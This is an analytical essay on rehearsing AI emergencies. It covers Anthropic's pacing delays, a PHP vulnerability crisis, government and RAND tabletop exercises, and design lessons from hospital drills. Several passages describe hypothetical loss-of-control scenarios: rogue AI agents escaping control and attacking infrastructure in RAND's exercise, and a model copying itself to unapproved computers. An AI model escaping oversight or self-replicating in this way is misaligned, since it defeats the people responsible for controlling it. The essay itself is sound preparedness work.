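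The 14-day wait could matter more because it applies to every new frontier model. If Anthropic maintained it throughout a period of rapid progress, Lifland expects it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers can keep using their previous model, which is only slightly worse. These estimates are not independent, but they all fall far short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped pacing might provide.

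The measures look better as practice, and Lifland himself thinks the 14-day wait is good for "practicing this pacing technique". Anthropic must now decide which models count as advancing the frontier and which research counts as improving capabilities. A researcher who wants to use the best model to fix a training bug will ask for an exception, and a manager will have to answer. It is better to have that argument now than when two weeks might determine whether a dangerous system builds a stronger one. The wait also addresses a danger that staged releases do not, because it restricts how a company uses a model internally before releasing it.

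The pretraining delay gives staff practice at switching to safety work. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that more than 100 people are moving. Anthropic also transferred large groups before Fable 5 and after the summer's incidents, so this is at least the third such move in 2026. Repetition might well make these moves quicker, as it did for the Swiss hospital pharmacies when they assembled their crisis teams. Nobody has published the data needed to check this, such as how long new arrivals took to become useful or how many faults they fixed.

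A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay might be "safety-washing", since Anthropic could have just finished a round of pretraining and moved on to the next stage of development, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter replied that someone inside the company would expose such a trick. Anthropic's embedded evaluators could settle the question more reliably if they were free to publish the company's original planned start date.

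Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects that the wait is absurdly short. He calculates that it would gain humanity only 84 days even if Anthropic applied it to six generations of models before losing control of them. He also criticises Amodei for proposing 60 to 90 days for everyone while refusing to adopt that period alone. The first objection matters less if the aim is practice, because a drill can be short. The second is more serious, because Anthropic is rehearsing a rule that it will follow alone only while doing so requires little sacrifice.

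Those rivals have so far responded only with statements. Lotz reports that on the day of Amodei's essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards and limits on how intelligent AI systems should become. A matching 14-day wait at OpenAI would be much better evidence that Anthropic had started a norm.

### The PHP emergency

In October 2026, two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, were a real test of the software world's disclosure routines. Security researchers had found the flaws by examining PHP with models from OpenAI and Google, and reported them to the maintainers. The maintainers released emergency fixes on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

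The usual routine for disclosing software flaws depends on secrecy. Researchers give maintainers up to 90 days to prepare a fix, then typically wait about 45 more days before publishing the details, so that users have time to install it. This time, news of the flaws became public early. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) describes widespread fear that attackers would use AI to exploit the flaws before website owners could install the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation (which runs Wikipedia) and other organisations temporarily limited access to their sites.

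Part of the routine worked. The researchers told the maintainers about the flaws, the maintainers produced fixes, and some large organisations had people who could quickly decide to restrict a major website. But the secrecy failed, and everyone else then had to act in a hurry. By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

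The timing alone is not enough reason to credit Project Glasswing with that result. The researchers who found the flaws used other companies' models, and there are several possible reasons why no wave of attacks came in the first five days. Website owners may have updated quickly, the flaws may have been hard to exploit on a large scale, or attackers may have quietly chosen a few valuable targets. Researchers could learn more by comparing how long different organisations took to install the fixes and checking whether those that had handled many AI-found flaws earlier in the year were faster.

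## Simulated AI crises in companies and governments

Website owners had to deal with the PHP flaws while attackers were already trying to exploit them. A company or government can also practise without releasing a model, by working through an invented emergency, which can be as severe as the organisers like. AI companies and government agencies now hold such exercises, although one prominent recent example was mostly about politics.

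### Preparing for a political backlash

Top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies have been privately working through what would happen after an AI catastrophe, as Curi reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (2026). They thought the most likely catastrophe was a cyberattack that cut people off from banking, the internet, or even power and water. It might start with AI agents escaping from a company's internal tests, or with a criminal finding an unexpected use for a public model. Many people in the industry told Axios in October that they expected a major event within 6 to 12 months.

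The executives were preparing mainly for the public and political revolt that would follow such an attack. According to Curi, the planning concentrates on educating members of Congress, because the companies want to influence the laws that politicians turn to after the first disaster. The planners assumed Democrats would try to shut AI down quickly, but expected this to be difficult, partly because the economy depends on AI construction and anyone can already download many capable models. These preparations would not help the victims of an attack, such as a hospital that had lost its computers.

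Political preparation can still be useful. The bill that British officials drafted after Exercise Cygnus became the basis of the Coronavirus Act, and Congress would probably do better with a considered draft than with one it wrote in a week. But civil servants wrote the British bill, while in this case the companies that might have caused the disaster would be advising on their own regulation.

Companies may be practising the emergency response as well. OpenAI told Axios that its teams discuss a range of scenarios in "preparedness exercises" and do not treat them as inevitable. It did not name the scenarios or describe any resulting changes, and Anthropic declined to comment. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether either company has practised, for example, shutting down a dangerous model that its own researchers are using.

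### Government exercises with AI companies

On 13 June 2024, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, held the first federal tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. More than 50 experts from companies and from the US and foreign governments met for four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) lists Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, OpenAI and the data-analysis company Palantir among the other participants.

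CISA did not initially disclose the exercise's scenario but later published it, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The scenario included AI-assisted phishing messages and attackers who tricked an employee into downloading a malicious AI model. This is fairly close to an ordinary hack of a single company, so it seems to have given participants little reason to practise cutting off a model that thousands of other organisations depend on.

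CISA later ran a second exercise. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* says both were meant to identify ways for companies and agencies to share information and work together. In January 2025 the agency drew on both exercises to publish a playbook for voluntarily sharing information about AI security incidents. The playbook is the clearest change anyone can trace to a simulated AI crisis so far, but it is a document, like most of the work British officials completed after Cygnus. If a company used the playbook in a real incident and got help sooner, that would be evidence of transfer.

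The US Army held its second AI tabletop exercise on 27 April 2026, with senior executives from a dozen companies, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the security company CrowdStrike. According to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026), the Army wanted advice on where to invest in automated cyber defences. The exercise was therefore partly a consultation, and several of the companies advising the Army sell such defences.

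Finance ministries may also start rehearsing AI crises. In October 2026, Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, announced that the G7 group of rich democracies intended to hold tabletop exercises on AI risks, as financial services become more digital and more closely connected. EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026) reported that officials had not set a date.

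### RAND's rogue agents

RAND, an American research organisation, has published a much fuller account of a simulated AI emergency. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe four two-hour tabletop exercises they ran over two months from spring 2025. Participants played the senior officials who advise the president on national security. They learned that a cyberattack of unknown origin had hit self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, investigators established that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading around the world and had begun taking over factories.

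In every session, participants wanted to know who was behind the attack, because the best responses to different attackers conflicted. They would treat an attack by China as an act of war and prepare for trouble around Taiwan. If rogue agents were responsible, they would need China's help immediately to lock down networks. Participants therefore looked for measures that made sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and protecting military communications.

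All four groups also wanted to shut down infected machines but thought the government would be bad at it. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. Any shutdown would need help from the manufacturers, some of them abroad. Participants wanted a detailed response plan and said the United States had not done the thinking needed to write one.

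Several of these findings are specific enough for an agency to act on, and no low-stakes release would have produced them. But the exercises collected opinions about what the government lacks and did not test the government itself. Current or former officials filled only 17 of the 50 places, 11 of those in a single session, and analysts filled the rest. RAND ran the exercises on its own initiative, so no agency had to act on the results.

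The scenario also determined some of the findings. Participants said an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had already spread so far, but RAND had decided how far they would spread. If the agents had been confined to one cloud-computing provider, participants might have asked for different powers. The demand for better attribution depends less on the scenario, since officials would need to know who was attacking them even in a milder crisis.

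### Games that teach and persuade

Some exercises are meant mainly to change how participants think. One is Intelligence Rising, a strategy game about the race to build advanced AI. CSER, a Cambridge University research centre that studies threats to humanity, describes three purposes for the game in *Intelligence Rising*. The game is meant to make radical change from AI feel more plausible to participants, especially policy staff in governments and companies; teach them lessons from AI governance research; and let researchers study how they think.

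In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) draw lessons from 43 sessions of the game that they ran over four years. They emphasise that races between developers are destabilising, that international cooperation is crucial to avoiding catastrophe, and that the interests of companies and nations are hard to align. Forty-three sessions is a lot for this field, and patterns that recur with different players are more convincing than one group's behaviour.

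However, a game designed to teach certain lessons will tend to teach them. If its rules reward players for racing and then punish everyone with an accident, players will learn that racing is dangerous whether or not the rules are realistic. Running the game under several sets of rules would show which lessons depend on the designers' assumptions. The published lessons also concern what players did during the game, so they are not evidence that anyone later decided differently at work.

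The US lawmakers who took part in a war game in July 2026 were also there to learn. They weighed responses to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure during a crisis over Taiwan (DiMolfetta, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*, 2026). Because legislators would not direct the response to a real attack, the exercise is better judged by whether they later change a law or a budget than by how well they played. The organisers of the smallpox exercise Dark Winter hoped officials would make such changes.

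### What is still missing

Several papers from 2026 suggest that governments are better at noticing an AI emergency than at responding to one. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, rated 24 countries' preparations as of August.

| Type of preparation | Countries with relatively stable arrangements |
|---|---|
| Detecting and monitoring signs of risk | About two-thirds |
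| Responding to incidents, recovering and reviewing | About 40% |
| Warning other countries, sharing cases and holding joint exercises | Fewer than 30% |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | About a quarter |
| Limiting what deployed AI systems may do | About a fifth |

These ratings rely on public information, as the Global Health Security Index does, so they could miss secret exercises and overrate countries whose plans exist only on paper. Still, RAND's participants described a similar gap when they wanted to shut machines down but did not know how.

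In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue that a state should settle in advance who will act, and with what authority, resources and expertise. Their example is an unreleased model that copies itself to rented computers. Officials don't need to estimate how likely this is before asking who would detect it, which agency would take charge and what legal power would let that agency order a shutdown.

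Their pilot study paired government capabilities with scenarios from four classes: cyberattacks, biological threats, loss of control over AI, and seizures of power. In the great majority of cases, the researchers judged that a government could not use the capability in time unless it had prepared. Existing institutions could cope somewhat better with cyberattacks and biological threats than with the other two. These results are very preliminary, because the researchers did the ratings themselves and had rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice.

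The pilot suggests another reason to prepare for loss of control in particular. In some loss-of-control scenarios, the response needed 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitute for any of them. If a government had a 90% chance of having each one ready, and the chances were independent, it would have about a 28% chance of having all 12 ready (0.9¹² ≈ 0.28). Exercises that test one agency at a time could go well 12 times and still leave the country unable to respond.

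Mengesha and colleagues' method for choosing scenarios may be more useful than their ratings. They choose three yes-or-no features, such as whether somebody intended the harm, and then look for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. This makes it harder to keep preparing for the same familiar threat, as Britain did with influenza. They note that 12 of the 15 national planning scenarios American emergency planners once used involved terrorism.

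*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls for incident response playbooks that people have tried out in practice, and for exercises specific to AI, because existing response models do not fit the most advanced systems. The researchers interviewed leaders in industry, government and civil society and asked experts to rank possible projects. Plans for responding to AI incidents came third for cost-effectiveness but did not make the top ten for importance. Some of the paper's contributors work for companies that sell AI security services, a conflict of interest they disclose.

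Deciding who has the authority to cut off access is harder. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that companies can respond to an emergency by restricting or withdrawing the model responsible, and recommends regular tabletop exercises so that staff remember how. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, wants working groups to agree on such steps beforehand and to know which group will lead. He would give two US agencies the central role, but neither can force companies to report AI incidents or punish them for failing to. The export controls that led to the Fable 5 shutdown were a blunt substitute for this kind of authority.

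Mehta also proposes measuring performance in exercises, which would be clearly better than asking participants whether they found the day useful. Organisers would record the time to triage (how long it takes someone to judge how serious a report is and pass it to the right people), how widely organisations adopted a fix, how long an intruder stayed in the system, and how good the disclosures were. The exercises would compare teams using his proposed warning system with teams using current arrangements, so they would have a control group, which most studies of exercises lack. Nobody has yet run these exercises, and a team could still improve its times by learning what the organisers like to test.

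### Simulation and live release compared

Simulations take much less time than holding back a product. RAND's four exercises took about 100 hours of participants' time, plus staff time to design and run them, whereas shelving GPT-6.1 Astra delayed OpenAI by a month or two. Organisers can also repeat a simulation with new people or a different attacker, and include the hospitals, power companies and police forces that a harmless release does not involve.

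People can admit what they don't know more easily when an exercise is private. A minister can ask who has the power to close a data centre without alarming the public or the stock market. But outsiders may never learn what went wrong, as the English councils discovered with Cygnus. Organisers could follow CISA's example and publish the scenario and the resulting playbook without saying who made which mistakes, which seems a reasonable compromise.

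Simulations are weakest at testing whether people will accept a loss. In a tabletop exercise, a chief executive can cancel a launch worth billions and still sell the product afterwards, so her rivals learn nothing about what she would do with a real model. Even Anthropic's 14-day wait puts more pressure on managers than such an exercise does.

A live release also exposes problems that nobody thought to write into a script. Before Project Glasswing, a scenario writer would have had to guess that volunteer maintainers would ask Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Someone playing Anthropic in a tabletop exercise could have announced that the company was blocking foreign users of Fable 5, although the real company could not block them.

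*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that plans for handling AI incidents are often not put into practice. It treats managing cyberthreats after Mythos as crucial preparation for later models. That is probably right, but this work is no longer low-stakes practice. A developer that relied only on real releases could not practise the most important decisions until it had a dangerous model.

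The evidence on learning is better for tabletop exercises, mostly in hospitals, than for AI releases. But no simulated AI crisis has yet been tested by a real event like the Manchester bombing. For now, the choice between simulation and live release has to depend mainly on which parts of a response each lets institutions practice.

Operations-based simulations can combine some of the advantages of both. During an ordinary launch, for example, a few senior staff could give the safety team an invented report that the model had helped someone make a pathogen, then time how long the report took to reach a person with the authority to stop the launch. The team would face real commercial pressure while responding to a danger the model does not pose. The organisers would need to step in before anyone alerted the police or cut off customers. Exercises also need safeguards because some cybersecurity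 tests of AI models in 2026 reached real outside systems by mistake.

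## What separated useful exercises from theatrical ones

A developer that sends its safety team a fake warning during a real launch may gain nothing if staff expect the warning or never fix the faults it exposes. Researchers, mostly in public health, have tried to identify which design choices make an exercise useful. They agree on many of them but have seldom checked whether exercises designed that way improve responses to real emergencies.

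### What research on design can show

Exercises differ in quality. In *Enhancing Public Health Preparedness* (2005), Shugarman, Eiseman and colleagues had experts score 37 public health exercises on 14 criteria, and the scores varied substantially.

Twenty years later, Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, found only 15 studies with design advice that public health agencies could use. They sorted the advice into ten themes, such as writing a realistic scenario, inviting the right people and choosing an evaluation that suits the exercise's aim. Ten of the studies described a single exercise, usually a tabletop, and much of the advice was the organisers' own reflections. Only six studies reported enough to meet more than half the items on a research quality checklist.

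One theme is that an exercise should have a single main aim. Dausey, Buehler and Lurie (2007), in *Designing and conducting tabletop exercises to assess public health preparedness*, describe running 31 tabletop exercises with American health departments. At first they assumed that one exercise could train people, build relationships and measure performance. But a facilitator who sees participants going wrong should stop and help them if the aim is training, and that help spoils the results if the aim is to measure what they can do alone. Dausey and colleagues also advise making participants take specific decisions under time pressure, such as whether to close the schools now. They caution that none of this is proven best practice.

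Savoia, Agboola and Biddinger drew on more than 70 exercises of their own and a panel of 61 practitioners for *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems' Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises* (2014). The panel agreed that people make different decisions when senior staff don't take part. If a whole agency is absent, participants have to guess what it could do and may guess wrong. The panel also wanted measurable objectives from the start of planning, and enough trained outside evaluators to find the root causes of failures. Savoia and colleagues add that evaluators usually watch individuals but draw conclusions about organisations. In an AI exercise, one excellent duty manager could therefore make a badly organised company look well prepared.

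*Public Health Emergency Preparedness Exercises* (Biddinger, Savoia and colleagues, 2010) similarly recommends realistic exercises that involve several professions and measure performance reliably. The agreement between these papers is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Biddinger and Savoia worked on two of them, and the 15 studies that Chambers and colleagues reviewed include the papers by Savoia's and Dausey's teams.

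*What components of emergency preparedness exercises improve healthcare practitioners' emergency response learning?* (Waring, Skryabina and colleagues, 2021) draws on 83 questionnaires and 10 interviews from four exercises with whiteboards and paper patients. Health workers felt better prepared afterwards, and they credited the effort they had put in beforehand, the realism of the exercise and how often they practised. In their later review of full-scale exercises, Waring and colleagues add that an exercise should last long enough for people to review what they did and practise the corrections before it ends. But the 2021 study measured what staff believed they had learned, and Savoia and colleagues did not examine whether people who do well in exercises also do well in emergencies.

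### Eight features and the evidence for them

The design research and the record of real emergencies together suggest eight features of a useful exercise:

1. It uses the plan that people will follow in a real emergency.
2. The people who would make the decisions take part.
3. It can fail, and the organisers define failure beforehand.
4. Outsiders evaluate it.
5. The organisers publish the findings.
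6. Each correction has an owner and a deadline.
7. Practice is recent, and people repeat it.
8. The scenarios vary.

Repetition has the best statistical support, from the statewide comparison of hospitals and the studies that retested people after several months. But almost all of these measurements come from other exercises rather than real emergencies.

Fewer examples support varying the scenario, but one is unusually clear. *372 Clean Slate* (McAlinn, Barton and colleagues, 2026) describes a drill that Denver Health, a public hospital, held in its children's emergency department in March 2025. The mock patient had a fever, a rash and a cough. The hospital's records software raised an alert for fever and rash, and staff had the patient in an isolation room within nine minutes. A month later, a real infant with measles came to the same department. The infant had a rash but no fever when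 staff checked, so the software raised no alert, and the family spent 62 minutes in the waiting room. Officials had to notify 149 people that they might have caught measles, although nobody did.

The Denver drill had several of the eight features. Staff used their real procedure and software, an observer recorded the times, and the emergency came only a month later. A second mock patient without a fever would probably have exposed the weakness. British pandemic planners made a similar mistake on a larger scale by repeatedly practising for influenza. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry has since advised governments to stop relying on a single worst-case scenario for each risk.

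Cases where owners and deadlines were missing show most clearly why they are needed. Nobody took charge of the actions from Exercise Alice. Dausey and colleagues found that health departments fairly consistently identified gaps they already knew about from earlier exercises or real outbreaks. The departments said they had lacked the time to make the changes and hadn't known how. Dausey's team therefore began ending each exercise by having participants choose up to three priorities and start an action plan. Owners and deadlines are probably necessary but not sufficient, since the work that followed Exercise Cygnus had a deadline and still ran two years late.

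Moderate evidence supports using the real plan and involving the people who would make the decisions. Manchester's hospitals successfully used a plan they had practised two months earlier, while its fire service learned too little from exercises because it left out its control room. Practitioners' opinions are consistent with these cases, but nobody seems to have compared similar exercises with and without senior staff.

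A definition of failure makes it much easier to find faults. Kyaw, Foote and colleagues (2026), in *Unannounced Drills Using Patient Actors to Evaluate Health Care Facility Readiness*, sent actors with symptoms of bird flu into emergency departments and clinics in New York, New Jersey and the US Virgin Islands. The facilities had agreed to take part, but staff did not know when the actors would come. A drill counted as successful if staff gave the patient a mask and an isolation room. The organisers set targets of one minute for the mask and ten minutes for the room. Staff succeeded in 44 of 73 drills (60%). They asked about recent travel in 58 drills, but at check-in they asked about contact with sick birds or other animals in only seven. This routine suited diseases that travellers bring home but would have missed one spreading locally, a fault that a satisfaction survey would not have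 revealed. Nobody yet knows whether the same staff will do better with a real case.

The evidence for outside evaluation and publication is the weakest. Dausey's team had the impression that outsiders were useful because they had no stake in local relationships, but never ran an exercise without them. Publication mainly helps other organisations learn, such as the English councils that waited years for the report on Cygnus. It may do little for the organisation that ran the exercise, and could make participants less honest.

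### Where the features conflict

Realistic exercises are expensive and can be hard to reuse. The studies that Chambers and colleagues reviewed recommend details such as the names of real people and organisations, but these tie a scenario to one place. A standard package set in an invented country can reach many more groups. According to Ratwatte and colleagues, whiteboard exercises create time pressure similar to that of live exercises, with much less cost and disruption. Organisers can therefore save money by being realistic only about the decision they want to test. For an AI release, they would use the real reporting channel and the real person with authority to stop sales, but the imaginary attack could be quite simple.

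Publishing the results of an exercise can make participants less candid. Savoia and colleagues write that many agencies keep their exercise data private because they fear public criticism. Participants may also hide their doubts from one another, depending on who is in the room. Dausey and colleagues considered seating people of similar rank together or bringing some groups in later. When they delayed the arrival of the police and others, participants complained that they had learned less about one another. Kyaw's team used a better compromise, in which each facility received its own report and the public saw only the totals. An AI developer could publish its response times and the faults it found, but leave out the names of junior staff and the details of any unfixed security hole.

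Varying the scenario makes progress harder to measure. *Assessment of Hospital Emergency Department Response to Potentially Infectious Diseases* (Foote, Styles and Quinn, 2017) reported that New York emergency departments masked and isolated the actor in 78% of 95 drills between December 2015 and May 2016. In the 2026 drills, emergency departments did so in only 23 of 42, or 55%. They may have got worse, but the test was also harder, because the earlier actors mentioned travel that suggested measles or MERS and the 2026 actors had not travelled. Some of the 2026 drills also took place outside New York City. Organisers can repeat one scenario to measure progress and add a new one to find out what staff have not prepared for.

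### Four AI cases compared

The table applies the eight features to GPT-2, the restriction of Mythos Preview, Anthropic's delay in pretraining its next model, and the industry's "day after" exercises. Each case is rated as a rehearsal, so testing the model does not count as evaluating the exercise. "Unknown" means public accounts do not settle the question.

| Feature | GPT-2 (2019) | Mythos Preview (2026) | Training delay (2026) | "Day after" exercises (2026) |
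|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the real plan | Absent | Present | Unknown | Unknown |
| Decision-makers take part | Present | Present | Present | Present |
| Failure defined beforehand | Absent | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Outsiders evaluate | Absent | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Findings published | Present | Present | Unknown | Absent |
| Corrections have owners and dates | Absent | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
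| Recent and repeated | Absent | Present | Absent | Unknown |
| Scenarios vary | Absent | Absent | Absent | Present |

Some of these judgements are close. Four research groups studied GPT-2 for OpenAI, but they evaluated the model and its effects, not how OpenAI made its decisions. Shevlane examined the decisions, but on his own initiative and mostly after they had been made. Repeated practice is counted as absent, although GPT-2's four release stages could qualify, because OpenAI did not keep up the routine, and within a few years outside testers were getting less time with new models.

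Mythos is rated "present" for using the real plan because Anthropic turned its sharing arrangements into a permanent programme for later models. Whether problems had owners and deadlines is harder to judge. Individual software flaws usually had an owner and a deadline, but public accounts do not make clear who at Anthropic had to solve the larger problem of overloaded maintainers, or by when.

The training delay could prove a good exercise or a poor one. Constantin reports that Anthropic will extend it if the company is not satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic could therefore fail the exercise, but "satisfied" could mean almost anything unless the company wrote down a standard in November. Its pause on generally releasing new frontier models will last until its misuse classifiers improve, which could also mean almost anything without a written standard. Amodei wrote that the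 company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That shows staff did a lot of work, but outsiders cannot tell how many serious issues remain.

Amodei describes Anthropic's measures as a "demonstration of our belief in these principles". A demonstration can be sincere and useful, but it can also be theatrical. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, made a related criticism of earlier slowdowns, telling Fortune (2026) that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not just ad hoc decisions. Anthropic's embedded evaluators could do some of that verification if somebody asked them to assess the delay itself.

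The "day after" exercises are varied because they cover both rogue agents and criminal misuse. But the planning Curi describes always seems to lead to a political backlash, so the scenarios may vary less in what participants have to do.

None of the four cases clearly has a definition of failure, an outside evaluation of the rehearsal, or corrections with owners and dates. These are the features most likely to embarrass the organiser. Executive attendance and favourable published reports are more common because they are much easier to arrange. Outsiders cannot tell whether the exercises were useful or theatrical because so much about them is unknown, though this does not show that the companies behaved badly.

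### A release drill for a mildly risky model

Suppose a developer has a model that is slightly better than existing ones at finding flaws in websites. The company plans to sell it to 200 businesses for six weeks before releasing it to everyone. All the figures that follow are also imaginary.

The company announces that the six-week restriction is partly practice and that an outside evaluator will send at least one false warning during it. This protects the credibility of the company's other restrictions. Customers agree in their contracts to one interruption of up to two hours, so staff can really switch the model off.

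Only the evaluator and two senior managers know the date of the drill. At seven on a Saturday evening, the evaluator reports through the company's ordinary form that someone is using the model to break into a water company. The evaluator has also created a test account whose activity seems to confirm the report. The two managers are ready to step in before anyone calls the police or the water company, and to stop the drill if a real emergency begins.

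The duty safety manager may restrict access without asking the chief executive. If she does not answer, a named deputy may do it. The company fails the drill if it takes more than four hours from the warning to restrict access, or if the person in charge waits for permission. The four-hour limit should depend on how much damage a real attacker could do in that time. Basing it on how fast staff usually work would make the drill too easy.

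The evaluator times each step and holds one debriefing the next day and another two weeks later, when people have had time to reflect. The evaluator publishes its report within 30 days, whatever the result. Within 60 days, the company publishes a list of corrections, with an owner and a deadline for each. These deadlines are shorter than the three and six months the UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended for governments, but this exercise is much smaller.

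Six months after the first run, the evaluator sends the same type of warning on another Saturday, when different people are on duty.

| Time taken (invented figures) | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| From the warning until somebody reads it | 5 hours | 0.5 hours |
| From then until it reaches someone who can restrict access | 9 hours | 1 hour |
| From then until access is restricted | 2 hours | 1.5 hours |
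| Total (limit: 4 hours) | 16 hours | 3 hours |

In the first run, the warning sat in an inbox that nobody checked at weekends, and then staff spent the night looking for someone willing to decide. The company then paid someone to read warnings at weekends and gave them the duty manager's phone number. The second run was 13 hours faster, and 12.5 of those hours came from the two steps the company had changed. This is better evidence of improvement than the total alone, because luck would be less likely to shorten just those two steps.

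One good result could still be luck. Suppose the company had changed nothing and met the limit half the time, depending on who was working. After failing the first run, it would have a 50% chance of passing the second, but only about a 6% chance of passing the next four in a row (0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06). A series of passes would therefore be much more convincing than a single one.

The evaluator should also send warnings that call for other responses. In one, a company researcher has copied the model to an unapproved computer, so cutting off customers does not help. In another, the alarming activity turns out to be a customer testing its own website with permission, so staff should leave the model on. Without cases like these, staff could pass every drill by switching the model off whenever they received a warning.

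Even if staff passed the drill many times, that would not prove they could respond as well when the stakes were higher, as the hospital in Denver discovered. The drill would show only that staff can interrupt a minor product for two hours. Withdrawing the company's most profitable model for two months would be a very different decision, and the duty safety manager might not have the power to make it.

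Better evidence could come from real warnings about minor misuse, which a company with many customers probably receives regularly. Denver Health could compare nine minutes with 62 because it had recorded times in both the drill and the real case. An AI developer could likewise time its response to every serious-looking report before and after the drills. If its response time for real reports also fell from 16 hours to 3, staff would be using what they had practised, although still not against a dangerous capability.

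### Who would run a drill that can fail

One objection is that no company in a race would volunteer for such an exercise. After the first run, the developer would have to admit that a warning about an attack on a water company had gone unread for five hours, while a rival that held no drill would have no such failure to disclose. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by more than a thousand employees of AI companies, similarly describes "intense competitive pressure" on each company not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by refusing to cooperate, although both would do better if they cooperated. Anthropic has also had public shareholders to consider since its stock market debut on 19 November, according to *Anthropic delays the training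 of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

This objection is much stronger against long delays than against drills. A two-hour interruption would hardly affect a company's position in the race, so the main risk is embarrassment. In the drills with patient actors, 69 facilities volunteered for a test that staff failed 40% of the time, which suggests that organisations will sometimes accept that risk. But the volunteers may have been unusually keen, and the published totals did not reveal which facilities had failed. There are so few leading AI companies that readers of similar totals could probably guess which ones had failed.

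Amodei expects his "Race to the Top" to counteract this pressure. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible policy, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the policy. This might persuade rivals to hold drills. But job applicants can more easily tell whether a company holds drills than whether the drills are difficult, so this competition could reward theatrical exercises as much as useful ones.

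Regulators could spare any one developer from having to go first by requiring every leading developer to take part. According to Ortutay, Amodei already wants mandatory testing by government agencies or by outside organisations that they license. These testers could also measure how quickly a company responds to a warning. But companies might concentrate on passing. Savoia and colleagues distinguish exercises for accountability, which need standard measures for comparing organisations, from exercises for improvement, which need detailed evidence about one organisation's faults. A regulator could reduce the conflict between these aims by punishing companies that refuse a drill or miss a correction deadline, but not those that merely fail the first run.

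Evaluators are probably the best people to run the drills. Those embedded in a company know its systems and could send a convincing warning through the right channel. But they may depend on the company for access, so somebody else should choose them and guarantee their right to publish. The independent body that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended for civil emergencies is a possible model, because it would assess preparedness without running the response.

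Insurers are a more speculative option. An insurer that had to pay for the damage from a hacked model would want to know how fast the developer could shut it down, and could offer lower premiums to developers that passed an unannounced drill. But insurers would have little past data for setting prices, and the richest developers could pay for ordinary losses themselves. Policies might also exclude the catastrophic losses that the drills are meant to prevent.

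Even if no government requires drills, several developers could let the same evaluator test them all within a few months and publish every result on the same day. No company would then look worse than its rivals just because it reported first.
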